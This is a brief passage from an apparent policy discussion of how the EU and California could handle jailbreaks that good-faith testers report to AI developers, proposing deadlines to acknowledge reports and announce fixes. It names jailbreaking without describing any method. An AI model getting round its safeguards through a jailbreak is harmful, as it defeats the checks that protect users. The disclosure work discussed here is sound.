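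A jailbreak that an honest tester finds before anyone misuses it will usually fall outside these definitions. The EU and California could cover such cases by requiring developers to acknowledge each credible report within a fixed number of days and to say when they have fixed the weakness. Finders would then at least know whether delaying publication had led to a fix, and regulators would not have to decide what finders may publish.
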